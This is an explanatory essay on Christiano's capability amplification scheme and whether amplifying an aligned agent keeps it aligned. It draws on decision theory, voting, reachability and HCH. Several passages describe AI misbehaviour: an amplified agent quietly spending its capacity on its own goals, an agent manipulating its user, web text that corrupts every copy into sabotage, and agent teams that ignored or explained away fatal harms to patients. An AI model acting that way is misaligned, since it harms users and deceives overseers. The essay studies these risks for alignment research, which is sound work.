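B could beat A on all four readings and still not be aligned at its own capacity, because that standard compares B with an optimally motivated system of the same capacity. Suppose such a system would score 10 at A's capacity and 100 at B's. A is aligned and scores 10. B scores 40, which is four times A's score but less than half of what B could achieve for the user.

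The cause of the 60-point shortfall matters. If people measure B's capacity by its computing power, B may just be badly organised, with copies that repeat each other's work or lose track of the task. If the measure already includes B's skill at organising its copies, the shortfall must come from B's motives. B might then resemble a dishonest accountant who leaves a client with four times her original savings after stealing an even larger sum. The client still ends up richer than an honest but mediocre accountant would have made her.

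Beating A is enough if A is the user's only alternative, the user can undo a bad decision, and the missing 60 points are just benefits the user goes without. Christiano similarly allows for an excellent agent with only a minimal understanding of human values, as long as it stays under human control and can learn more later. Until then, it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing something terrible because it did not know that people would find it terrible.

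A shortfall is dangerous when B's decisions are hard to reverse, or when B is using the rest of its capacity for purposes of its own. It can also build up if B becomes the starting point for another round. In the table below, the best possible score grows tenfold in each round and the actual score grows fourfold:

| Round | Best possible score | Actual score | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100% |
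| 1 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 640 | 6.4% |

Testers who compare each agent only with the one before it will see a fourfold improvement every time. But by the third round, the agent delivers less than a tenth of what it could, and if motives explain the gap, it is using most of its ability for something other than serving the user. The testers can measure A's score, but they cannot easily correct for this because measuring the best possible score would require the optimally motivated system that everybody is trying to build.

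### Blackwell's ordering of information

B usually has more information than A. Decision theorists have worked out when more information leads to better decisions, and their results depend on whose goals the decisions serve.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for every decision. An experiment, in his terms, is a source of signals, such as a weather forecast, in which the probability of each signal depends on the true state of the world. A decision problem is a set of actions, each with a known loss in each state. One experiment is "more informative" than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can achieve every pattern of expected losses achievable with the other. Blackwell took this definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

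A forecast that is right 90% of the time, in wet and dry weather alike, is more informative than one that is right 70% of the time. Someone with the better forecast could reverse a random quarter of its predictions and be right exactly 70% of the time. They can therefore do anything that a user of the worse forecast can do, and would normally do better by leaving the predictions alone. Blackwell proved that one source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. The converse is that if one source is more informative than another, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Blackwell (1953) proved this in general in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, after Sherman and Stein had proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes.

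This ordering is partial too. One forecast might predict rain before every wet day and half of the dry ones, while another predicts it before only half of the wet days and none of the dry ones. Neither is a noisy version of the other. A farmer who would lose the whole harvest to rain would want the first forecast, but someone who would lose a fortune by cancelling a fair on a dry day would want the second.

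Blackwell also found that several meanings of "better" rank sources the same way if they must hold for every decision problem. One could require a source to allow results that are at least as good as another's in every state of the world, on average, or in the worst case. These requirements give the same ranking because the set of all decision problems is so varied. For example, a weighted average of the losses in one problem is a plain sum in another problem whose losses have been scaled to match the weights. The three meanings give different verdicts on A and B because a user has only a particular set of jobs in mind.

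If B keeps everything that A observes and adds to it, then A's information is a degraded version of B's, and B can do at least as well for the user in any decision. Blackwell's result doesn't guarantee that B will do so, because he assumes that whoever receives the signal chooses the action to reduce the loss in question. If B has a different goal, it can have much better information than A and serve the user worse.

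### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a related result about a single decision-maker. As Torsell (2024) puts it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the same result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

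Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state the theorem in terms of observations that a person can make before choosing an act. If P(o) is the probability of making observation o, and EU is the expected utility of an act, then:

Σ P(o) × max EU(act, given o) ≥ max EU(act)

The left side adds up the value of the best act for each possible observation. The right side is the value of the best single act for someone who hasn't looked. The left can't be smaller, because a person who has looked can always choose the act they would have chosen without looking. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise the country's total net income. It can do at least as well by choosing the best tax system for each state as by imposing one system on all of them.

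For example, a bet on a horse wins or loses $1 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. A tipster predicts a win half the time. The horse wins 70% of the time when the tipster predicts a win, and 30% of the time when the tipster predicts a loss. Someone who hears the tip for free can bet only when the tipster predicts a win. They gain 40 cents on average when they bet and nothing when they don't, so the tip is worth 20 cents. They may still lose any given bet, since the theorem guarantees only a better expectation.

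Suppose an agent hears the tip and decides whether its user bets. If the agent wants what the user wants, the user gains the same 20 cents. If the agent wants the user to lose money, it bets only when the tipster predicts a loss, and the tip costs the user 20 cents on average. Without the tip, this agent could not have harmed the user on average, because the bet was even. Good's inequality uses the same utilities on both sides, so it guarantees that evidence helps the decision-maker by the decision-maker's own standards. Applied to B, it shows that B gets more of what B wants.

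Good also assumes that the observation takes no time or money and that making it does not affect whether the available acts succeed. But B takes an extra day, and not all of its extra work is observation in Good's sense, because B spends much of its time working out what follows from things it already knows.

Looking can seem to hurt even somebody with good motives. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered from 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so they become two-thirds confident that the number is even, which is wrong. When the hand is at an even number, they become equally confident that it is odd. If a ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 for correctly guessing odd or even, they will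 buy a losing ticket every time they look, and they can work this out beforehand.

The example depends on a disputed idea, that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received. Ahmed and Salow argue only that the idea is not obviously wrong, and therefore that Good's theorem is less of a platitude than it seems. If they are right, something similar could happen to B. An agent that combines thousands of rough reports from its own copies may not know exactly what it has learned, and could then become more confident but less accurate.

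### Total trust

Blackwell and Good both assume that one person gets the information and makes the choice. A user who relies on B lets B do both. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) study when it is rational to hand over a choice in this way, which they compare to giving somebody power of attorney.

They say that a person "values" an expert if, in any decision whatsoever, the person expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities settle the choice as by picking any of the options personally. This is hard to check directly, because there are endlessly many possible decisions. Dorst and colleagues therefore looked for an equivalent condition on what the person believes about the expert, and called it total trust. If X is any quantity and t is any number, then

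E(X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the person's own expectation. For example, a client who totally trusts B and learns only that B expects a plan to save at least 100 hours must herself expect it to save at least 100 hours. The same has to hold for every other quantity and every other threshold. Dorst and colleagues proved that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when the person values the expert.

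The expert doesn't need to be perfect or even sure of being an expert. Suppose a client thinks two possibilities are equally likely. She believes an adviser will be 90% confident of the first if it is true and 80% confident of the second if that is true. Either way, the adviser is uncertain but closer to the truth than the client is, so she should let the adviser's opinion decide any bet she makes on the matter.

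Dorst and colleagues also proved that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. Developers can therefore ask A and B to estimate things that will become known later, such as how long a repair will take, and compare their accuracy. Such a test supports trust only on the kinds of question it covers. For example, people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain without letting the forecaster decide whether to throw out last week's bananas. Dorst and colleagues leave a full theory of this local trust for later work.

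The power of attorney in this theory is also limited because the expert supplies the probabilities but the client supplies the utilities. In effect, the expert works out which option is best for the client and chooses it. Someone could therefore meet every condition of total trust in B's beliefs and still be wrong to let B decide, if B would use those beliefs to pursue different goals.

### Handing decisions to an agent with other goals

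In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to experts with goals of their own. They found that it matters enormously whether a person hands over every decision or only some.

A person will be willing to hand over every decision to an agent only if the agent shares every preference between acts that she would have if she learned exactly what it believes and wants and updated her own beliefs accordingly. Herrmann and colleagues proved this for cases where both maximise expected utility, the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and the range of possible acts is rich enough. They describe the condition as near-perfect alignment, and they expect the problem to be harder with real AI systems, whose goals are much less clear.

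With a limited set of decisions, an agent's competence may or may not make up for its having different goals. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she should open it, which gives her an average of 2. She could instead let Bob decide, and he can first look into another box that tells him one value hers does not contain. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave her box closed whenever the two remaining values averaged below zero, and she would average about 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it closed and sometimes leaves it closed when she would want it opened. Alice then averages about 1.92, slightly less than she gets without him, because Bob's different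 goals lower her average by 0.42 and his information raises it by only 0.33.

An agent's reach, which Herrmann and colleagues define as the range of problems and options it has access to, can also affect the comparison. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those three and two more that contain only gains. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 alone and 1.9 through Bob. She would still do better through Bob if he kept 1 unit each time. B's tools similarly give it a longer reach than A. But a longer reach can include worse options, such as sophisticated manipulation, which Herrmann and colleagues mention as an option that an AI might have and a person would not.

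Whether B's motives have to be nearly perfect therefore depends on how much its user delegates to it. A user who wants B to check a certain kind of code, where the range of possible harm is known, can accept some difference in goals if B is much better at the job than A. Bootstrapping is more demanding because B has to judge whatever a successor might do, so the user comes much closer to handing over every decision.

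Herrmann and colleagues also consider a user who does not know how good an agent's judgment or motives are and finds out by repeatedly choosing whether to delegate and seeing what happens. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule settled on the right choice. They add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise, because a user cannot risk a catastrophe in order to learn from it.

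## The argument that more thinking makes an aligned agent better

According to the Bootstrapping Lemma, an aligned agent's decisions improve when it spends more computation on them. If ≻ stands for "serves the user better than", the claim is:

If A is aligned and B = Amplify(A), then B ≻ A

In the ALBA post, Christiano offered this lemma as an intuition, without a formal argument, although mathematicians normally use "lemma" for a small result that they prove on the way to a larger one. Most people share the intuition, since they expect to decide better after a day's thought than after a second's, especially with colleagues and a computer to help.

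A conservative version of the argument has two premises. The first is that B can always do as well as A, because B contains A and can run it once and return its answer. The second is that B has strategies that A lacks. B can split a question into smaller ones, put the same question to several copies of A with different instructions, or run a computation that A has no time for. Many of these attempts may fail, but if one of them works on even a few decisions and B uses A's answer for the rest, B does better than A.

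Let q₀ be the value to the user of A's answer to some question, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the values of the answers that B's other strategies produce. If B always picks the best answer, it achieves

max(q₀, q₁, q₂, …) ≥ q₀

The inequality is certain because extra options can't hurt somebody who ignores them whenever they are worse. Good's theorem holds for much the same reason. But B may not be able to pick the best answer, because nobody tells B how good each answer is.

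### Getting more out of what A already knows

The question about salt and sugar shows how B can improve on A. A doesn't know which of the two is more soluble, but B can work it out from three facts that A does know. A's answers are no better than before, but B uses them in a way that A didn't think of.

In Christiano's version, a person chooses the questions. If B consists only of copies of A, one of those copies has to think to ask how people measure solubility. An agent that never thinks of this will keep saying "I don't know", however many copies it can call.

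Christiano described four ways to build B, each giving the copies of A more freedom than the one before. In the simplest, one copy gives a hint to another copy, the leader, which then makes the decision. The leader benefits from twice as much thinking, and the hint only has to be better than no hint.

In the next scheme, the leader can ask other copies as many questions as it likes. If a client wants to travel with her elderly mother, the leader might ask one copy about trains and another about hotels with lifts. The hint is the special case in which the leader asks a single copy what would be useful to know.

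The third scheme lets every copy call further copies, so the copy working on hotels can assign each town to a separate copy. Messages can contain pointers to other copies as well as words. A copy that has read 50 hotel reviews can refer the leader to the copies that remember them instead of repeating them all.

Finally, Christiano added a large shared memory and the ability to run programs. Any copy can write a program, run it on the contents of the memory and see the result, for example to compare the prices of every possible combination of flights. The leader now receives only the location of the client's request in the memory instead of the request itself, and it can let a program determine the final action.

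### Voting among copies

Asking several copies the same question is the strategy whose gain is easiest to calculate. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of five copies has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five copies are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

B therefore gets 84% of such questions right, while A gets 70%. This is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more reliable as that number grows, and its reliability approaches certainty.

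If the copies share all their errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many copies vote. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports an example from a test of legal document understanding. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of 30 items, so voting could not have changed those answers.

Partly shared errors put a ceiling on the gain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof of this for a simple model in which a hidden score determines whether each voter is right, and the scores of any two voters have correlation ρ. If a is the accuracy of one voter and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy of an unlimited number of voters is

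Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) ÷ √ρ)

For a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, this is about 83%, so an unlimited number of these voters does slightly worse than five independent ones. For ρ = 0.5, it is 77%.

Voting can even make B worse than A. Suppose each copy of A is right 90% of the time on six questions out of ten, and 40% of the time on the other four, which are misleading. Its average is still 70%. A vote among five copies raises the score on the easy questions to 99% but lowers it on the misleading ones to 32%, for an average of 72%. A vote among a very large number of copies will get every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, scoring 60%. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Voters may be independent once we account for everything that influences them all, but some of those shared influences will make most of them wrong.

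Different models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The problem may get worse as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more correlated errors among more accurate models.

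Longer thinking has a mixed effect on this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, which made the remaining errors harder to outvote. But errors also became much rarer, and the share of problems on which a model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%.

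B's builders can make a vote more accurate by using voters that are less alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the panels of AI judges that mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones had the most accurate majority votes. But a B that contains other models is no longer built only from A, and its builders would have to find out whether those models are aligned too.

Voting also requires that the copies can give the same answer. Christiano imagined a decision with 99 good options and one bad one, where each copy picks an option at random. If the copies with good options cannot agree on one of them, there may be no way to tell which option is bad, and the risk of choosing it stays at 1%. A client's trip can usually be planned well in many different ways, so the copies would have to discuss their proposals as well as vote on them.

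### Knowing when to fall back

B can fall back on A's answer, but it has to recognise when it should. Suppose A knows that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, but mistakenly believes that it dissolves only 2 grams of sugar. B will then calculate that salt is 180 times as soluble as sugar and report this with confidence. On its own, A would have said that it didn't know, which is more useful to the user than a wrong answer. B should have fallen back on A's answer, but nothing in the calculation showed B that the result was wrong.

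Suppose A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and B's extra work corrects 15 of the 30 wrong answers but makes 20 of the right ones wrong. If B always uses the new answer, it scores 65, which is worse than A. If it always knows which answer to keep, it scores 85. The difference comes entirely from how B chooses between the two answers, and that choice is made by copies of A, which got 30 of the questions wrong.

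Models do sometimes spoil right answers. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, made an open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 think for various lengths of time about problems from a US mathematics competition. On one problem it had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. It then began to worry that it had counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198. Its accuracy over all the problems was 28.2% after 500 tokens, rose to 55.8% after 12,000, and slipped to 54.9% after 16,000. (Zhou and colleagues also count how often answers changed, but those counts imply a far steeper fall than the accuracy scores show, so the scores are the better guide.)

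Here, overthinking reduces accuracy far less than thinking increases it. A system that always thought for 16,000 tokens and never fell back would still get almost twice as many problems right as one that stopped at 500. But on a different set of problems, the best stopping point varied from about 1,500 tokens for the easiest to 8,000 for the hardest, and a model cannot necessarily identify how hard a problem is. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models produced on average 64% of their thinking after their answers had reached peak accuracy.

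Picking the best of several answers seems to be harder than producing a good one. At least one model was right on nearly every question about Colombian law, but no vote could identify which. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting answers by how confident the model seemed, across eight models and five sets of problems, and none reliably beat a simple majority. B is much more likely to pick well when it has an outside check, such as running a program to see whether it works, but it has no such check on whether a client will be glad she took a job abroad.

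### Inputs that corrupt every copy

In the ALBA post, Christiano raised a difficulty that affects the fallback. Some inputs might make A stop trying to help its user, and if B passes such an input to its copies of A, the input corrupts them too. In *Universality and security amplification*, he illustrates this with a group of copies of himself. If one copy in a million went bad by chance, the others could outvote it. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade every copy that saw it.

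B can still be worse than A, because it reads much more and can do much more. A defender of the lemma could reply that A fails on that input too, but B meets such inputs more often. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains text that corrupts both agents. If A reads one page for each decision, it meets such text once in 10,000 decisions. If B reads 1,000 pages for each decision, it meets such text in nearly 10% of them. A corrupted B can also do more harm, because it is more capable and has better tools.

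Christiano proposes to remedy this by breaking an input into pieces small enough to be harmless and letting no copy see the whole. In one example, an agent fails whenever it reads a particular phrase. If each copy reads only one word and answers questions about it, the group can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would then have to get the group to produce the phrase, which should be harder.

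Splitting up inputs this way works only if the simplest attack on one copy is more complicated than the pieces. Christiano suggested testing this by generating random questions and checking whether any of them corrupts a careful person. He thought checking the equivalent of 100 million questions was feasible, and he would have been surprised to find a successful attack among them. He later concluded that splitting up inputs this way can't provide the security on its own.

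Even if it could, the remedy conflicts with the fallback, because B can return A's answer only if some copy of A reads the whole input, and the remedy forbids that. A group that splits every sentence into words will also translate French worse than a single copy that reads the whole sentence. So for each input, B has to choose between the guarantee that it does no worse than A and protection from whatever corrupts A. For example, it could show the user's own requests to one copy in full and split up everything it finds on the web. That is sensible, but B could misjudge which sources to trust.

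### The same agent as adviser and as component

When an agent advises a user directly, it sees the whole request and is responsible for the whole answer. Inside B, most copies of A get part of a job from another copy, so they may behave differently.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, they asked for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, two goals that cannot both be met. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones.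 The teams saved money by missing those cases, but the instructions stated that a missed case was fatal, so it is hard to believe that the teams served the user better.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harmful results, and more likely to ignore or explain away any harm they found. Coders reasonably stuck to their own assignments, but that left nobody responsible for the patients. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one coder the authority to fix anything that violated them.

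The effect also depends on the model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) measured how often agents ask for information they need. One model, Sol, still asked 96% of the time in teams of ten, while another, Muse, went from asking 48% of the time in teams of two to 18% in teams of ten. Muse also gave fewer answers in a valid format as the teams grew, so it may have been struggling with the task rather than leaving the work to others.

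These results weaken the claim that B does no worse than A simply because it is made of A. B's builders can repair much of the damage by having one copy of A review the whole job and take responsibility for it, but that copy then reads everything, including any input that could corrupt it.

### Thinking longer about what the user wants

More thinking might make B cleverer without making it better at understanding what the user wants. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested this with users who reveal what they want gradually and change their minds, for example by asking for a restaurant in New York and then specifying Brooklyn. GPT-5.1 solved 98% of a set of school mathematics problems when it received each one in full, but 82% when the request changed six times before arriving at the same problem. Turning its reasoning mode off made almost no difference,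 with scores of 97.5% and 83%. A little training on such conversations helped more, raising a small model's score from 64% to 76%. That model needed to get better at discarding old instructions, and extra thinking time did not help it do so.

Other tests of understanding people give similar results. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points and made them 3 to 21 times slower. *JaleesBench* (2026) rates models on the spiritual counsel they give. Thinking barely affected the ratings of the three models that its creators retested, even though one of them could solve a well-known reasoning puzzle only with thinking turned on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models agreed with each other about as much with thinking as without, although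 three became more consistent in how they judged people from different groups.

Thinking helps when a model has a written specification to follow. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that most thinking models followed written specifications better than their non-thinking counterparts. Those pairs may differ in training as well as in thinking time, but *SIGMA* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It trained a model on a written specification of good behaviour, and turning off the model's thinking lowered its alignment scores on two or three of four tests.

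These experiments suggest that extra thought helps a model apply a standard it already has, but helps it much less in working out what a particular person wants. They test only a mild form of amplification, in which one copy thinks for longer. B has other options, such as asking the client or reading her old emails. An aligned A would want to use them too, but B would benefit from the new evidence about the client rather than from longer thought.

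### Why nobody has proved the lemma

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, concluded in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* that the theory behind ALBA was "not amenable to formal analysis". Proving that amplification works would require a mathematical model of agents that reason with limited time and memory. No existing model of this kind implied that a scheme like HCH would work, and even if one did, a theorist would still have to show that real people fit it. The usual models in decision theory don't help, because their agents already know everything that follows from their beliefs and so gain nothing from thinking longer.

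Taylor attributed much of the difficulty to a mismatch within ALBA. It is meant to align systems that learn from feedback, but amplification relies on deliberation, which often gets no feedback. For example, nobody marks each step of a philosophical argument right or wrong.

Taylor also had a practical complaint. It is plausible that amplification works, but believing this doesn't give a researcher a detailed model of why it would. Without such a model, it is hard to prove anything or decide what to study next.

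Christiano replied that he was more optimistic. He thought theorists could analyse amplification with a realistic amount of philosophical progress, and perhaps without a full account of limited reasoners. He was aiming for an argument from plausible assumptions about the world, backed by very good evidence for those assumptions, and did not expect a formal proof.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked what this evidence could be. One could compare B's conclusions with those of a group of people who have a safe environment and as much time as they need. But nobody can observe what that group would eventually conclude about philosophical questions, and agreement on questions people can check does not rule out rare cases where B goes wrong. Christiano answered that B only has to be more competent than A without starting to optimise for something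 harmful, and does not have to match the group. He thought people could establish B's competence by experiment.

Dai objected that an AI that can't work out what its user would want on reflection is incompetent in that respect, and may be incompetent in others. The experiments with thinking modes partly support this objection, because a model can become far better at competition mathematics by thinking for longer without getting better at following a user who changes her mind. Christiano's experiments would therefore have to measure B's competence at serving its user separately from its other abilities.

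## What no amount of amplification can reach

The Bootstrapping Lemma is about a single step from A to B. Even if it holds at every step, the gains may shrink. An agent that scores 1 and then gains 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on improves in every round but never scores more than 2. Anyone who plans to repeat amplification needs to know how far it can go. *Capability amplification* introduces two concepts, reachability and obstructions, for working this out.

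### Reachability

Christiano considers only policies that people can run efficiently, for example those that a neural network with ten layers can carry out. Let A⁺ be the amplification of A, which is the policy of agent B, and let ⪰ mean "at least as good as" in his ordering of policies. A policy C is reachable from A if either of these is true:

- A⁺ ⪰ C
- some efficient policy D is reachable from A, and C is reachable from D

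C is reachable from A if a chain of efficient policies leads from A to C and the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next one. Each link represents a round of bootstrapping, in which the amplified policy A⁺ is the slow system and the next policy D is a fast successor that may fall short of it. Ideally, every efficient policy would be reachable from the trivial policy ∅, which does nothing. The amplification of ∅ is what people can do from scratch in the time allowed.

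A simpler test would be to amplify A repeatedly and see whether the result ever matches C. Rohin Shah at first assumed the definition worked this way, and explained in a comment on Christiano's post why this test would give different answers.

Suppose we score assistants out of ten for how good they are. Amplifying A produces an assistant that scores 6, amplifying that one produces a 7, and further rounds add nothing, because these assistants write polished reports but ignore requests from other copies. D scores only 5, but it works well with copies of itself, and its amplification scores 9. D is reachable from A because A's amplification scores higher than D. An assistant that scores 9 is reachable from D, so under Christiano's definition it is also reachable from A. It is not reachable from A under the simpler definition, because amplifying A repeatedly never gets past 7.

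Another commenter, Chris Leong, objected that Christiano's definition is not very useful unless somebody knows how to find D. A vast number of policies are worse than A⁺, and there is no obvious way to pick out the few that amplify well. A policy can therefore count as reachable even if nobody can reach it in practice. The definition also makes negative results stronger, because an unreachable policy is out of reach even for builders who choose the best possible successor every time.

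### Obstructions

An obstruction divides the efficient policies into a low group and a high group so that no amplification of a low policy is at least as good as even one high policy. No chain can lead from a low policy to a high one, because some link in it would have to go from the low group to the high group.

There is an obstruction whenever some policy is unreachable from A. The low group consists of A and every policy reachable from A, and the high group consists of all other policies. If the amplification of a low policy matched a high policy, that high policy would be reachable from A and so would belong in the low group.

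This lets researchers look both for methods of amplification that reach more policies and for obstructions that rule policies out. If a method reaches every policy that its obstructions don't rule out, they know exactly how far it can go. Each obstruction applies to a particular method, so a better method may reach policies that it rules out.

### A function stored in somebody's head

Christiano gives an example of an obstruction that is easy to prove. Suppose his brain encodes a random function f, which assigns either 0 or 1 to every string of 0s and 1s. The only way to learn f's value for a string is to give him the string, one bit per second, and ask.

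If amplification takes N seconds, nobody has time to give Christiano more than N bits. A policy is in the low group if somebody could carry it out using a table of f's values for strings of up to N bits. Amplifying a low policy combines copies of it with some help from Christiano. The table can replace the copies, by the definition of the low group, and it can replace Christiano because he never hears a longer string. The amplified policy therefore needs only the same table, so it stays in the low group however many times the amplification is repeated.

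With N = 3, the table has 14 values, for two strings of one bit, four of two bits and eight of three bits. Because f is random, these values give no clue to its values for the 16 strings of four bits, and an agent that has to guess will be right about half the time, however many copies it runs. Doubling the time to six seconds only raises the limit to six bits.

Many other tasks on long strings do not have this problem. A line of people can find out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, even if each reads only three bits, because each can pass on the word "odd" or "even". With f, a copy of Christiano that has heard three bits cannot write a note that lets a fresh copy continue from there, because the fresh copy would have to hear the same three bits first.

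### When such a limit matters

How much the limit matters depends on what f contains. If its values are arbitrary, the user loses nothing, because any other random bits would do just as well. Christiano's worst case is that f contains information about how to act effectively, such as by making accurate predictions. An agent without f might then lose out to a competitor that has it.

In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), Christiano credits Wei Dai with a more realistic version. People learn some skills by practice, and may be able to use them only on the kind of input they practised on. For example, a doctor might recognise a rare disease on seeing a patient but be unable to explain how. Splitting the case among many copies of the doctor would then lose the skill.

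Christiano replied that B could relearn the skill from the evidence instead of extracting it from the expert. This depends on whether people who never had the skill could develop it, given enough copies and the right data. The approach works if hospitals have kept good records, but it helps less if the doctor learned from thirty years of patients whose cases nobody recorded in enough detail.

Amplification may also fail to give an agent knowledge of human values, since an agent may not be able to learn what a person values by talking to her for a day, however clever it is. Christiano thinks this obstacle may be real but is not very important, because he would accept an agent that for now understands only the basics, such as that people want to stay in control and don't want their agents to fall behind competitors. One commenter objected that computers act so fast that an agent with a crude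 idea of what people would find terrible could cause a catastrophe while people were still formally in control.

### The fixed point

Another way to find the limits of amplification is to ask where it would lead if it continued forever. Let H be what a human can do in one day with every available tool except the agent. Starting from ∅, the first amplification uses only H. The second uses H and copies of the first, but since those copies use only H, the second ultimately uses only H too. The same substitution works in every later round:

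∅⁺ = H working alone

∅⁺⁺ = H consulting copies of H

∅⁺⁺⁺ = H consulting copies of H, who consult further copies of H

If everybody in the tree consults ten others, the work takes 1 person-day after one round, 11 after two and 1,111,111 after seven.

Under some technical assumptions, the sequence approaches a policy Ω that further amplification does not change:

Ω⁺ = Ω

Christiano describes Ω as very similar to HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of the same tree. No computer could run it, but it has a short description. If there is something it cannot do, amplification cannot reach a policy that does it.

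The assumptions are needed because some sequences never settle. If H always asks a copy for its answer and then gives the opposite, the answers alternate between yes and no forever. The assumptions must also ensure that the starting point stops mattering after enough rounds. This was not true of the imaginary assistants above, where one route stopped at 7 and another reached 9.

Real systems will usually stop short of the limit. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training a model to imitate its own amplification leads to HCH only with infinite data, model size and training time. A successor that also learns from new data or from rewards for results might go beyond Ω, but because of that extra learning rather than amplification.

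The substitution also works without a human. If B consists only of copies of A and some tools, amplifying B just adds more copies of A. Without new training, amplification can't exceed what an endless tree of copies of A could do with those tools.

This makes the quality of the starting agent important. Christiano thought amplification should be easier than building a good agent from scratch, partly because the builders already have a slightly weaker agent. Shah replied that having a weaker agent doesn't make the problem any easier by itself. If there were an efficient way to strengthen any weak policy, people could start with a randomly initialized neural network, apply the method repeatedly and end up with a powerful aligned agent. That isn't plausible, because a random network asked for a hint produces only noise, and consulting a thousand of them doesn't help.

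Shah made an exception for a starting agent that is already strong, such as a human working on short inputs for a short time. He also thought the ample time and computation could help a lot, and was fairly optimistic that a human who thought for long enough could reach what now counts as superhuman performance. But amplification has to achieve this in a structured way, through many short periods of thought instead of one long one.

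### A textbook whose authors don't understand it

Christiano illustrates the difficulty with the task of writing a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. To make the task hard, he supposes that H has never encountered calculus and works for only one day. It may be impossible to teach H general relativity in that time. If so, nobody in the tree will ever understand the theory, but together they have to write a correct explanation of it.

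Today's language models are trained on a lot of physics, so relativity would not pose this difficulty for them, but an idea as far beyond them as relativity is beyond H could.

Yudkowsky posed a similar problem, in which each agent lives for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end. Together the agents have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this method because he could not think of an everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for somebody to use it in a design. He suspected that the agents could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a program they did not understand. He was not even sure that people of slightly below-average intelligence would ever invent the wheel if each of them lived for one day.

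Christiano answered that people can divide up anything they can express formally. Somebody who has never heard of a derivative can follow the rule that turns x³ into 3x² and x⁵ into 5x⁴, and somebody else can check the result. In his view, intuition is a fast way to reach conclusions that formal rules would reach slowly, and B is allowed to be slow. People can also divide up a theory by having each person represent one of the constraints it places on the world. His answer is more convincing for deriving equations than for writing the textbook, because no formal rule determines which explanations will confuse a student.

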